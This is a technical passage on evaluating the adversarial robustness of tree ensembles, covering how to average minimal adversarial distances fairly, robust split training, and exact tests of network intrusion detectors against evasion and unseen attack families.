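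Scoring each model only on the inputs it classifies correctly can also favor a less accurate model, because its score may leave out difficult inputs, which often lie near a decision boundary. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this by scoring every model on the same 100 test images, which all the models classify correctly. These images are easier than average, though, and adding an inaccurate model could change the set and therefore every model's score.

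### Constant classifiers and infinite distances

A classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite ε* everywhere, so it gets a perfect score on any measure that ignores accuracy.

Robust accuracy accounts for errors, but it can still be misleadingly high for a model that always predicts the same class. If 90% of the test inputs belong to that class, the model's robust accuracy is 90% at every radius. The adversarial success rate η from the section on norms, which is based on the ratio of robust accuracy to ordinary accuracy, is then 0, the best possible value.

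Less extreme versions of this can occur in practice. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* warns that a model can easily gain robustness by mostly predicting the majority class, and suggests that some of its boosted models may have done so on a fraud dataset. On that dataset, a robustly boosted model had a median accuracy of 0.78 both with and without attacks, while an ordinary random forest fell from 0.77 to 0.10. We would hope for equal accuracy with and without attacks from a robust model, but a constant classifier would produce it too, so we need the accuracy within each class to tell them apart.

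Accuracy should therefore always appear next to ε*, along with the share of the largest class if the classes are unbalanced.

A non-constant model can also have some infinite distances, especially when the attacker can change only certain features. A single infinite distance makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the distances are infinite. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%, which is impossible for such a model because its curve levels off above zero.

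We can cap the distances to get a finite mean. If every feature lies in [0, 1] and the attacker has to stay in that range, no l_∞ distance between two permitted inputs exceeds 1, so 1 is a natural cap. The choice of cap can change which model has the larger mean. If A's fourth distance were infinite instead of 0.50, its mean would be 0.265 with a cap of 1 and 0.04 with a cap of 0.1, while B's would be 0.08 in both cases. All models need the same cap, and the results should include the number of capped inputs.

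### Unsolved inputs

An input's distance is infinite if the solver proves that no label change exists. If the solver runs out of time, the exact distance is unknown, but the solver usually gives a lower bound L and, if it found a label change, an upper bound U.

Dropping unsolved inputs can bias the mean, because they are not a random sample. Treating U as exact can make the model look too robust, as may have happened with the hardened model of Kantchelian and colleagues.

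Keeping both bounds is better. Suppose 90 of 100 inputs are solved, with a mean ε* of 0.05, and each of the other ten has an ε* known only to lie between 0.04 and 0.12. The mean over all 100 then lies between 0.049 and 0.057. At a radius of 0.10, each of the ten unsolved inputs could be robust or not, so the robust accuracy is known only to within ten percentage points. The median lies between the median of the lower bounds and the median of the upper bounds, with the exact ε* of each solved input used as both bounds.

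If the solver found no label change for some input, U is infinite or equal to the cap. The interval for the mean may then be too wide to be useful, but the interval for the median often stays narrow.

Whole models can be missing from a comparison in the same way. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* allowed 48 hours for training, tuning and verifying each method on each dataset, and left out methods that could not finish. Such an omission shows that the method took too long, but gives no evidence about its robustness.

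### Averages over few inputs

Exact solving is slow, so many published averages cover only 50 inputs. The usual measure of their precision is the standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the distances and n is the number of inputs. The standard error with 50 inputs is about three times as large as with 500.

Distances are often skewed, which makes the mean of a small sample less reliable. Model A's four distances have a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the standard error is 0.12, almost as large as the mean. For a robust accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points with 500 inputs and 11 with 50.

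Curves have the same problem. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues plot the success rate of several attacks against the radius, using 500 inputs for the attacks and 50 for the exact solver. Each input moves the exact solver's curve by two percentage points, and part of the gap between that curve and the attacks' curves may come from the different inputs.

### Conflicting results on ijcnn1

Two papers give conflicting answers to whether robust training helped a boosted model on the ijcnn1 dataset. Chen and colleagues found that it raised the mean exact distance. The main results of Zhang and colleagues, who state that they used the same models, suggest that it lowered it. These are the published exact l_∞ averages:

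| Source | Standard model | Robust model | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.030 | 0.036 | 500 |
| Zhang and colleagues, main results | 0.031 | 0.022 | 500 for the standard model, 1,000 or 500 for the robust one |
| Zhang and colleagues, appendix | 0.031 | 0.036 | 500 |

For the robust model, the appendix agrees with the earlier paper, but the main results do not. The main results and the appendix conflict in l_2 as well as l_∞. The robust model's average l_2 distance is 0.025 in the main results and 0.046 in the appendix, compared with 0.043 for the standard model.

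A solver error is unlikely to explain the 0.036. On the 500 inputs in the appendix, a verifier gives the robust model an average lower bound of 0.032, and an attack gives an average upper bound of 0.038. The true average for those inputs must lie between the two, so it cannot be 0.022. Unless the 0.022 is a mistake, it must come from other inputs, another model or another way of computing the average.

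How misclassified inputs are counted does not seem to explain the gap either. The robust model's test accuracy is 95.9%, so if 0.036 were the average over correctly classified inputs only, including the misclassified ones as zeros would lower it to about 0.035.

The choice of inputs could have a larger effect. The attack's average for the robust model also falls, from 0.038 on 500 inputs to 0.025 on the 5,000 inputs used for the attacks in the main results. If the exact solver ran on 1,000 inputs that included the original 500, the other 500 would have to average only 0.008 for the overall average to fall to 0.022.

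Neither paper states which test inputs it used. The documentation for Chen and colleagues' code, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees* page, shows that users can choose where in the test file to start and how many inputs to attack, so two runs on 500 inputs may cover different ones. The script measures distances from the predicted label and averages them over all the inputs it attacks, but the published averages may not have been computed with these settings.

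Sample size cannot explain every difference between the main results and the appendix. The robust model's exact l_∞ average on breast-cancer is 0.401 in one and 0.415 in the other, and on diabetes the figures are 0.112 and 0.121. These test sets have only 137 and 154 inputs, so the averages in both places should cover every input.

Misclassified inputs don't explain the difference between the breast-cancer figures, 0.401 and 0.415, in any simple way either. The robust model classifies 97.8% of the test set correctly. If 0.415 were the average over the correctly classified inputs, including the misclassified ones at a distance of zero would lower it only to 0.406. If 0.401 were the average over the correctly classified inputs and 0.415 the average over all inputs, the three misclassified inputs would have to average about 1, the full range of a feature.

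The cause of the ijcnn1 discrepancy therefore remains unknown. The 500-input averages are better for comparing the two models, because Zhang and colleagues give no average for the standard model that can be compared with the 0.022. By the 500-input averages, the robust model does about 16% better, though there is no standard error for this difference. However, it makes about twice as many errors on the test set, 4.1% compared with 2.0%.

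### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following steps avoid the problems above:

1. **Fix the measure first.** Choose the norm, the feature scale, the permitted changes, the cap and any radius of special interest before computing distances. All models need the same choices.
2. **Draw one random sample of test inputs.** Use it for every model and publish the input indices. The first 500 rows may not be representative, especially if the data are in time order, as in ijcnn1.
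3. **Keep the misclassified inputs.** Count them as zero in the main score, and report the accuracy and the mean over correctly classified inputs separately.
4. **Compute the same kind of distance for every model.** Use exact values if possible. Otherwise, run the same verifier and the same attack on all models with the same time limit.
5. **Check unexpected results.** Run every label-changing input through the real model, and make sure that no lower bound exceeds an upper bound for the same input.
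6. **Compare the models input by input.** Subtract one model's distance from the other's on each input, then report the mean difference with a confidence interval.
7. **Show the curves.** Plot robust accuracy against ε for all models on the same axes, and give the median, the number of capped inputs and the number of unsolved ones.

Step 6 matters because some inputs are easy to attack in any model. Subtracting the two models' distances for each input removes much of this shared variation. If the distances have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both models and a correlation of 0.8, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.032. Testing each model on a separate sample would take five times as many inputs per model for the same precision.

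For A and B, the differences are −0.06 three times and +0.42 once. Their mean is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.12, so these four inputs provide almost no evidence about which model has the larger mean distance in general. For larger samples that are skewed, a bootstrap is a good way to get a confidence interval. It repeatedly draws inputs from the sample at random, with replacement, and recomputes the difference each time. Each draw has to keep an input's two distances together. The same method works for differences in medians and in robust accuracy.

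If some inputs are unsolved, each difference becomes an interval. When model 1 has bounds L₁ and U₁ and model 2 has bounds L₂ and U₂, the difference in ε* lies between L₁ − U₂ and U₁ − L₂. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives an interval for the mean difference. For the two MNIST 2 vs. 6 models in the previous section, the robust model's mean advantage lies between 0.214 and 0.278. The exact difference on the same number of inputs is 0.252.

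This interval covers only the uncertainty left by the solver. To include sampling error as well, we can compute a bootstrap confidence interval for each endpoint and report the outer limits. If the resulting interval includes zero, more solving time will help narrow it when the bounds are far apart, and more inputs will help when the sampling error is large.

We also can't conclude much about two training methods by comparing one model from each, because training often involves randomness. To compare methods, we have to train several models with each and treat the variation between them as a further source of uncertainty. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* repeats its experiments seven times and reports medians. A method can fail badly in a few runs and still have a good median, so with this few runs it is better to show every result.

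## What measured distances show about tree ensembles

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues used their exact method to compare tree ensembles with other kinds of models. The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models and the least robust. Later measurements show that the distances depend strongly on how the trees are trained.

### The 2016 benchmark

Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven models to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, using 11,876 training images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They tuned each model to minimise its error on the 1,990 test images, so the error rates below are slightly optimistic.

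| Model | Test error | Distances |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an l_1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression with an l_2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees of depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees of depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Maximum of linear classifiers (30 per class) | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | from attacks |
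| Support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | from attacks |

An error rate of 0.20% means four misclassified images and 0.25% means five, so the five most accurate models are practically tied. To compare robustness, Kantchelian and colleagues picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and measured their adversarial distances in l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞.

The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool in all four norms. Even the logistic regressions, which made at least six times as many errors, took larger changes to fool. The SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the neural network and the maximum of linear classifiers were about equally robust.

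The distances for the neural network and the SVM are only upper bounds, so these two models may be less robust than they look. The distances for the other three models are exact, so the comparison with them is unaffected. On these 100 images, the tree ensembles were less robust than the linear models.

Boosted trees were even easier to fool than deep networks, although they are very far from linear, so a model can be fragile without being nearly linear. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that this bears on the theory, proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are nearly linear over short distances.

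The logistic regression trained with an l_1 penalty, which leaves large weights on a few pixels, was clearly less robust than the one trained with an l_2 penalty. To see why, suppose the input is (1, 1) and the label changes when a model's score falls from 1 to 0. If the score is x1, the distance is 1 in both l_1 and l_2. If the score is the average of x1 and x2, the distance is 2 in l_1 and 1.41 in l_2. Tree ensembles may have a similar weakness if they rely on a few pixels, but the benchmark does not test this.

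### Hardening against l_0 changes

Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a hardened boosted model with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each tree, they run their fast l_0 attack on every training image. The attack changes up to 28 pixels, the length of the image's diagonal, to push the current model's score as far as it can towards the wrong label. The next tree trains on both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels. Changing 28 pixels is not enough to make a 2 look like a 6.

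The hardened model has 1,000 trees, each six levels deep instead of four because shallower trees made too many errors. Its test error is 0.20%, slightly lower than the ordinary boosted model's.

Its l_0 distances were larger than those of any other model, including the SVM. But in l_1, l_2 and l_∞, it was less robust than the ordinary boosted model, which was itself among the least robust.

The losses are more certain than the gain because the hardened model's distances are only upper bounds. The true l_0 gain may be smaller than measured, and the true losses in the other norms may be larger.

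If the l_0 gain is real, an attacker has to change more pixels but by a smaller total amount. That would mean the hardened model has many thresholds very close to the pixel values in the data. The training examples could have caused this, since they changed a few pixels by any amount but never changed many pixels slightly.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests another reason. Adversarial boosting adds examples that fool the current model to the training data, but only later trees learn from them. The first trees stay in the ensemble unchanged and may remain its weak point.

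Their own training method makes every tree robust from the start. With the same number of trees, depth and learning rate as in the 2016 benchmark, it raised the mean l_∞ distance on 100 images from 0.064 to 0.315. An ensemble of that size can therefore be less fragile on this task than the benchmark model was.

### Forests and boosted trees

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published exact l_2 distances for ordinary random forests and ordinary boosted trees. The table compares the two on six of their nine datasets. Chen and colleagues trained the boosted models and reported their accuracies.

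| Dataset | Trees (forest / boosted) | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, boosted | Mean l_2 ε*, forest | Mean l_2 ε*, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 / 4 | 97.4% | 96.4% | **0.402** | 0.280 |
| diabetes | 25 / 20 | 77.5% | 77.3% | **0.146** | 0.073 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 96.3% | 99.8% | **0.194** | 0.183 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 / 400 | 82.3% | 90.3% | **0.066** | 0.049 |
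| ijcnn1 | 100 / 60 | 91.9% | 98.0% | 0.028 | **0.043** |
| MNIST | 400 / 400 | 90.7% | 98.0% | 0.018 | **0.043** |

Neither kind of ensemble is more robust on every dataset. The forest has the larger mean distance on four of the six datasets. The boosted model has the larger mean on ijcnn1 and MNIST, and on MNIST it is more than twice the forest's. In l_∞, the forest is ahead on seven of the nine datasets and behind on the same two.

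The depth limits were the same for both kinds except on diabetes, where the forest's trees had up to eight levels and the boosted trees up to five. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boosted models have 200 trees per class, so the 400 trees are those for the two classes that matter in a given attack. The forest averages cover 100 inputs, while the boosted averages cover 500, or the whole test set for breast-cancer and diabetes.

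Differences in accuracy make the distances harder to compare. The forests make far more errors on the four larger datasets, and misclassified inputs still count toward the mean distance because Zhang and colleagues measure from the predicted label. The accuracies are close only on breast-cancer and diabetes, where the forests have clearly larger mean distances. These are the two smallest datasets, so they are weak evidence about forests in general.

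The size of the gap also depends on the norm. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the forest's mean distance is 6% larger than the boosted model's in l_2 and 86% larger in l_∞ (0.121 compared with 0.065). In l_∞, changing many pixels by the same amount gives the same distance as changing one, and this seems to help an attacker more against boosted trees. On the three image datasets, the boosted models' l_2 distance is 2.8 to 3.8 times their l_∞ distance, while for the forests it is 1.6 to 2.1 times.

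### Training that moves thresholds away from the data

The standard algorithm for training a tree tests many features and thresholds at each node and keeps the split with the best score S, which measures how well the split separates the classes. The score depends on which training points fall on each side but not on how close they are to the threshold. A split can therefore get a perfect score even if a tiny change would move several points across it.

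Chen and colleagues replace the score with its worst value when every training point can move by up to ε in l_∞. The robust split is

(j*, η*) = argmax over j, η of [ min over ‖x′_i − x_i‖_∞ ≤ ε of S(j, η, {(x′_i, y_i)}) ]

where j is the feature, η is the threshold and y_i is the label of point i. This is a max-min problem, because the tree maximises a score that an imagined attacker minimises. Each split tests one feature, so only points within ε of the threshold on that feature can change sides.

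If m points are that close, there are 2^m ways to place them, and finding the worst one is NP-hard in general. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases:

- no point moves
- all the points near the threshold go to the right
- they all go to the left
- they all switch sides

The lowest of the four scores stands in for the true minimum. Checking them adds only a constant amount of work for each threshold.

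Suppose a node has six training points with a single feature. Three are negative, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.48, and three are positive, at 0.52, 0.62 and 0.9. The score is the number of points that the split classifies correctly when each side predicts its majority label. (Real boosted trees use a score based on the loss, but the procedure is the same.) With ε = 0.1, three of the possible thresholds score as follows:

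| Threshold | No point moves | All go right | All go left | All switch sides | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| 0.50 | **6** | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.57 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.50, which classifies all six points correctly but lies only 0.02 from two of them. Robust training sets it at 0.34, which misclassifies the point at 0.48 but is at least 0.14 from every training point. If misclassified points count as having ε* = 0, robust training raises the mean ε* from 0.21 to 0.23 and the number of points robust at 0.1 from four to five.

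The four cases can miss the worst case. At 0.57, an attacker could move the point at 0.48 to the right and the point at 0.62 to the left, and leave the one at 0.52 where it is, so that only three points are classified correctly. The rule is therefore a heuristic and does not guarantee any particular robustness.

Andriushchenko and Hein, whose exact method for stumps appeared earlier, train against a bound on the worst case. For a training point x with label y (+1 or −1), the margin y·F(x) is positive if the ensemble F classifies the point correctly. Its lowest value within the radius satisfies

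min over δ of Σ_t y·f_t(x + δ) ≥ Σ_t min over δ of y·f_t(x + δ)

where f_t is the output of tree t. The right-hand side is the independent-tree bound from the section on lower bounds. The training loss falls as the margin grows, so computing it from this bound gives a certified loss, one that is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Each new tree is chosen to reduce the certified loss over the training data. For stumps, their exact l_∞ method takes the place of the bound.

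This loss also favours thresholds far from the data. In the worst case, a tree that splits at 0.50 in the example misclassifies both middle points, while one that splits at 0.34 misclassifies only one point.

### How much robust training raises ε*

In their paper on robustness verification, Chen and colleagues measured the exact l_∞ distances of boosted models trained with the max-min rule. They averaged the distances over 50 inputs for covtype, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and MNIST, and over up to 500 for the other datasets.

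| Dataset | Training radius | Mean ε*, ordinary | Mean ε*, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.264 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| webspam | 0.05 | 0.00076 | 0.015 | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.091 | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.313 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0084 | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| diabetes | 0.2 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
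| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.400 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| covtype | 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.046 | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The mean distance rose on every dataset, but by very different factors. On MNIST it grew 24-fold with no loss of accuracy. On HIGGS it tripled, but accuracy fell by five percentage points and the robust model's mean distance was still less than 1% of each feature's range.

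The largest loss of accuracy was on cod-rna, a dataset in the original training paper. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, more than tripling the number of errors, while the mean distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054.

Training with a radius of ε can leave the mean distance well below ε. The mean distance is 17% of the training radius on HIGGS and 23% on covtype, but close to the radius or above it on the image datasets.

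The data limit what any training method can achieve. Suppose two inputs from different classes are a distance D apart and a model classifies both correctly. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so their values of ε* add up to at most D. The classes in HIGGS probably overlap a lot, since even the ordinary model gets 24% of the test inputs wrong. If so, few inputs can have a large ε* unless the model misclassifies nearby inputs from the other class.

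Robust training sometimes improved accuracy, as it did on breast-cancer and diabetes, but these two test sets are so small that each gain amounts to only about two more correctly classified inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that thresholds far from the data are also less sensitive to random noise in the training set, and that the more cautious score may reduce overfitting.

The rule also increases the adversarial distance of single trees. On ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, it raised the mean exact distance from 0.096 to 0.358 and accuracy from 92.9% to 98.6%. On diabetes, it raised the distance from 0.060 to 0.203 but lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 68.8%.

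Training in l_∞ also helped in other norms, unlike hardening in l_0. In the exact results of Zhang and colleagues, the mean l_2 distance rose from 0.043 to 0.701 on MNIST and from 0.183 to 0.803 on MNIST 2 vs. 6, but barely rose on ijcnn1. The mean l_1 distance on MNIST 2 vs. 6 rose from 0.568 to 1.78, though this average covers 50 images. Moving a threshold further from the data means that a larger change is needed to cross it, as measured in l_1, l_2 and l_∞, but not in l_0, which counts a change to a feature the same whatever its size. This fits the earlier finding that stumps trained in l_∞ can fail when a single feature changes freely.

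### Depth and number of trees

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* tested how the size of an ordinary random forest affects its robustness. The forests had 5, 11, 25, 56 or 125 trees of depth 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9, and the six datasets had at most 10,000 samples each. For each forest, the paper chose an l_∞ radius using the rule from the section on norms, which aims for a 10% attack success rate. This radius is roughly the 10% quantile of ε* among correctly classified inputs, so it describes the most fragile tenth of them rather than the average.

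Deeper forests tended to have smaller radii on the Adult census dataset, German credit data and a fraud dataset. Depth had no clear effect on ionosphere, which has only 351 samples. The paper suggests that small trees can already learn everything useful from such a small dataset, so further splits add little.

A tree of depth 3 has at most 7 splits and a tree of depth 9 has at most 511, so deeper trees are more likely to have a threshold close to any given input.

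The number of trees had little or no effect once the forest had enough of them. Adding trees adds thresholds but gives each tree a smaller share of the vote. These two effects may roughly cancel out, though the experiment does not test this.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of boosted trees on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST by keeping only the first k trees of a longer training run. Fooling the robust models required much larger changes at every ensemble size. On MNIST, robust training slightly reduced accuracy with 20 trees, and adding more trees gradually made up for the loss. These distances come from an attack, so they are upper bounds on the minimal distance.

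In a separate experiment, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compared training methods at one fixed radius per dataset, chosen by the same 10% rule using forests with tuned settings. Each cell below gives the median accuracy without an attack, then the median robust accuracy at that radius, both in per cent. "Robust splits" means the max-min rule.

| Dataset | Radius | Forest | Forest, robust splits | Boosted trees | Boosted trees, robust splits | Boosted stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein |
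|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 93 / 84 | 95 / 87 | 94 / 83 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 94 / 88 | 85 / 80 | 91 / 80 | 92 / 90 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 74 / 71 | 69 / 66 | 73 / 70 | 73 / 72 |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 81 / 81 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| Malware | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 60 / 57 | 56 / 45 | 59 / 46 | 60 / 60 |
| Fraud | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 76 / 73 | 76 / 3 | 74 / 41 | 78 / 78 |

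On Wine, German credit and Adult, the ordinary forest is nearly as robust as the best model in the table. The tuning rewarded robustness as well as accuracy, so it may have found robust settings without special training. Robust splits raised the forest's robust accuracy by 16 percentage points on the malware dataset and by 63 on the fraud dataset.

For boosted trees, the same rule clearly helped only on the fraud data. On the other datasets, robust accuracy improved no more than ordinary accuracy, apart from one point on Wine. The paper leaves this unexplained, and it seems to conflict with the large gains that Chen and colleagues measured. One difference is that the paper tuned the training radius along with the other settings, while Chen and colleagues used fixed and often much larger radii. The tuned radii may have been too small to make much difference.

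The boosted stumps are the most robust models on the malware and fraud data. The fraud result is subject to the earlier doubts about boosted models that mostly predict the majority class. The stumps are also slow to train, taking 47 minutes on the fraud data, compared with about 3 seconds for boosted trees with robust splits.

The fraud data also show that robust accuracy can fall steeply. The radius was supposed to make a forest lose about a tenth of its correct predictions, but the forest in the table lost 87% of them. Many inputs may have almost the same ε*, for example because they share a feature value and so are equally far from the nearest important threshold. A tiny difference in the radius or the threshold could then change the result for most of the dataset.

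The paper also found that forests take about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, with the exact l_∞ distance taking 21 seconds per input to compute for their HIGGS forest and 52 minutes for the boosted model. The two papers used different solvers and models, and one checked a fixed radius while the other searched for the minimum, so neither result shows which kind of ensemble is generally easier to solve.

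### Neural networks and tabular foundation models

Exact distances are hard to compute for neural networks, and exact verifiers cannot handle the large networks used today. Comparisons of trees with neural models therefore often report how many attacks succeed at a given radius instead of measuring ε*.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They trained a random forest and two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent, on 1.2 million records of network traffic. Without an attack, the forest was 99.98% accurate. When the attack could change each feature by up to 0.01 standard deviations, the forest's accuracy fell to about 27%, while the convolutional network's was still 95.5%.

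The attack uses the gradient, which a forest does not have, so Raj and colleagues created the altered inputs using the convolutional network and then tested the forest on them. When an altered input changes the forest's label, the size of the alteration is still an upper bound on ε* for that input, so at least 73% of the test inputs have an ε* of 0.01 or less for the forest. An attack designed for trees might find more such inputs. The network's 95.5% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because a stronger attack could reduce it.

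The features may better explain why the forest was easier to fool than the networks. They include a flow identifier and a timestamp, which could separate the classes almost perfectly if the researchers recorded different attacks at different times. A forest that relied on these features could be both highly accurate and very easy to fool. Raj and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the forest's abrupt thresholds and the networks' smooth boundaries, but any classifier's label changes abruptly at its decision boundary, and ε* depends on how close that boundary is.

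The study also reports CLEVER scores, which are statistical estimates of the smallest label-changing perturbation. The scores were below 1.5 for scanning attacks such as ping sweeps and above 8 for password guessing. This suggests robustness varies greatly between classes, though the scores are not proven upper or lower bounds.

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table with labelled rows, they predict the labels of other rows without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models by corrupting the labelled rows. Replacing each value with its rank in its column lowered accuracy by 8.0 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 10.1 for TabICLv2, but only 0.4 for Mitra.

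These figures measure sensitivity to corrupted reference data, not the distance from an input to the decision boundary. For such a model, ε* also depends on the labelled rows, because changing them can move the boundary. To compare the model with a tree ensemble, one would have to keep those rows fixed, train the ensemble on them, and change only the input to be classified.

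## What a large distance says about real attacks

If an input has a large ε*, no permitted change smaller than ε* alters its label. This applies to one input, one model and one set of permitted changes. The model is hard to attack in practice only if those changes cover what attackers can do and future attacks resemble the inputs we measured. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* examines both conditions in network intrusion detectors that use the same kinds of model.

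### An exact test of two intrusion detectors

The detectors classify flows, which are records that summarise a network connection by its packet counts, sizes and timing. The study trained a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees and two neural networks on benign traffic and six families of attack. It set each model's alarm threshold so that about 1% of benign flows would cause a false alarm, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

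The study assumes that attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim responds. This lets them change 42 of the 82 features. They can alter the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, but not server responses, TCP flags or protocol fields. An ε* computed over all 82 features might therefore depend on changes that attackers can't make.

The table shows how many attack flows the tree ensembles still detect when an exact solver searches for evasions. The budgets are l_∞ radii, measured in standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The second column gives the largest change to a typical feature.

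| Budget | Largest typical change | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9-fold | 99.8% to 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 98.8% to 99.3% | 99.3% to 99.7% |

The solver found 55 evasions. The ranges come from the 49 flows it left undecided, either because it ran out of time or because its solution did not evade the real model. The study does not report the time limit or the total number of searches. The sample sizes imply about 20,640 searches, with up to 1,032 flows for each combination of five seeds, two models and two budgets, and the published percentages fit this total.

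At a budget of 0.2, XGBoost still detected 99.7% of flows under the study's simpler search over split points, but the exact search certified 100.0%. An exact search of the same flows should find every evasion the simpler one found, so its figure should be no higher than 99.7%. The two searches may have used different flows, or the simpler one may have moved some flows outside the budget when it rounded and reordered their values. The difference is too small to affect the main result.

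The study fixes a budget instead of minimising the distance, so it gives two points on the curve of robust accuracy against ε but not ε*. At least 98.8% of the sampled attack flows have an ε* of 0.5 or more for the forest, counting only permitted changes that turn an alarm into a benign label. If the rest count as zero, the mean ε* is at least 0.494 for the forest and about 0.497 for XGBoost. The true means could be much higher, so we cannot tell from these bounds which model has the larger mean.

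The study suggests that the trees do well because many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, but it does not test this. If so, the result depends heavily on the assumption about which features the attacker controls. An attacker who controls both ends of a connection, as a botnet operator can, might be able to change those features too.

### Impossible and implausible inputs

A common objection to ε* is that the nearest label-changing point may be an input that cannot occur. The intrusion study's other attacks often produced such inputs. Some features are determined by others. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. The study checked eight such identities. Every original flow satisfied them, but 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke at least one that involved a changed feature.

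Recomputing the dependent features after every step barely changed the detection rates. Under the SimBA attack at a budget of 0.5, the forest's rate went from 99.8% to 99.7% and XGBoost's from 99.3% to 99.4%. Even a flow that satisfies all eight identities may not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

Impossible inputs are less of a problem for a large ε* than for a small one. The flows that the exact solver certified stay certified when we add constraints to exclude such inputs, but some of its 55 evasions might be impossible.

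The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) calls an adversarial example plausible if it looks realistic and coherent to a person such as a domain expert. An attacker can still send an implausible input unless something stops it. Khouna and colleagues can use an isolation forest to exclude such inputs when computing ε*, but the result is right for an attacker only if the deployed system rejects them too.

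Such a filter may be weak. The intrusion study trained an isolation forest on benign traffic and allowed it the same 1% false-alarm rate. The forest flagged 10.5% of attack flows on average across the six families, and only 0.5% when SimBA attacked it with a budget of 0.5. A defender who relies on a filter should therefore measure the distance to inputs that get past both the filter and the classifier. The review likewise recommends attacks designed for the specific defence.

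Penalties for unrealistic inputs can also miss the inputs close to the original, which are the ones that matter for ε*. In AURORA, Silva and colleagues' testing tool, an input that breaks the rules for categorical features gets an extra penalty only if it is further from the original than the plausibility threshold. An impossible input within that threshold therefore gets no extra penalty.

A large ε* can also be misleading, because attackers do not always need to keep their changes small. Someone scanning a network for open ports may be willing to scan a hundred times more slowly, since the scan would still find them. For a typical feature in the intrusion study, a hundredfold change is a perturbation of about 1.4, far beyond the 0.5 that the exact search covered. A distance is useful as a security measure only if it reflects how much a change hinders the attacker, and an l_p norm may not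 do that even after we exclude all impossible inputs.

### Attacks of a new kind

If a known attack flow has an ε* of 0.5, the detector flags every flow that an attacker can reach from it with permitted changes smaller than 0.5. A new kind of attack may lie much further away, and the detector may label it benign without any perturbation.

To test this, the intrusion study removed one attack family at a time from the training data, retrained the models and measured how many of that family's flows they detected. The removed family stands in for a zero-day attack, a type the detector has never seen.

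| Family left out | Test flows per seed | Forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Distributed DoS | 5,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% |
| Brute force | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% |
| **Mean of the families** | | **76.2%** | **40.2%** |

The two denial-of-service families probably resemble each other enough that training on one helps detect the other. The last two families have few flows, and their results vary a lot between seeds. The forest's results for port scans also vary between seeds. It detected 81% to 85% of them with two seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three.

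Both models detected 99.7% of flows from known attacks under the strongest of the study's adversarial attacks with budgets up to 0.2. That is 23.5 percentage points higher than the forest's detection rate on new attack families, and 59.5 points higher than XGBoost's. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the gaps were 16.5 and 28.1 points.

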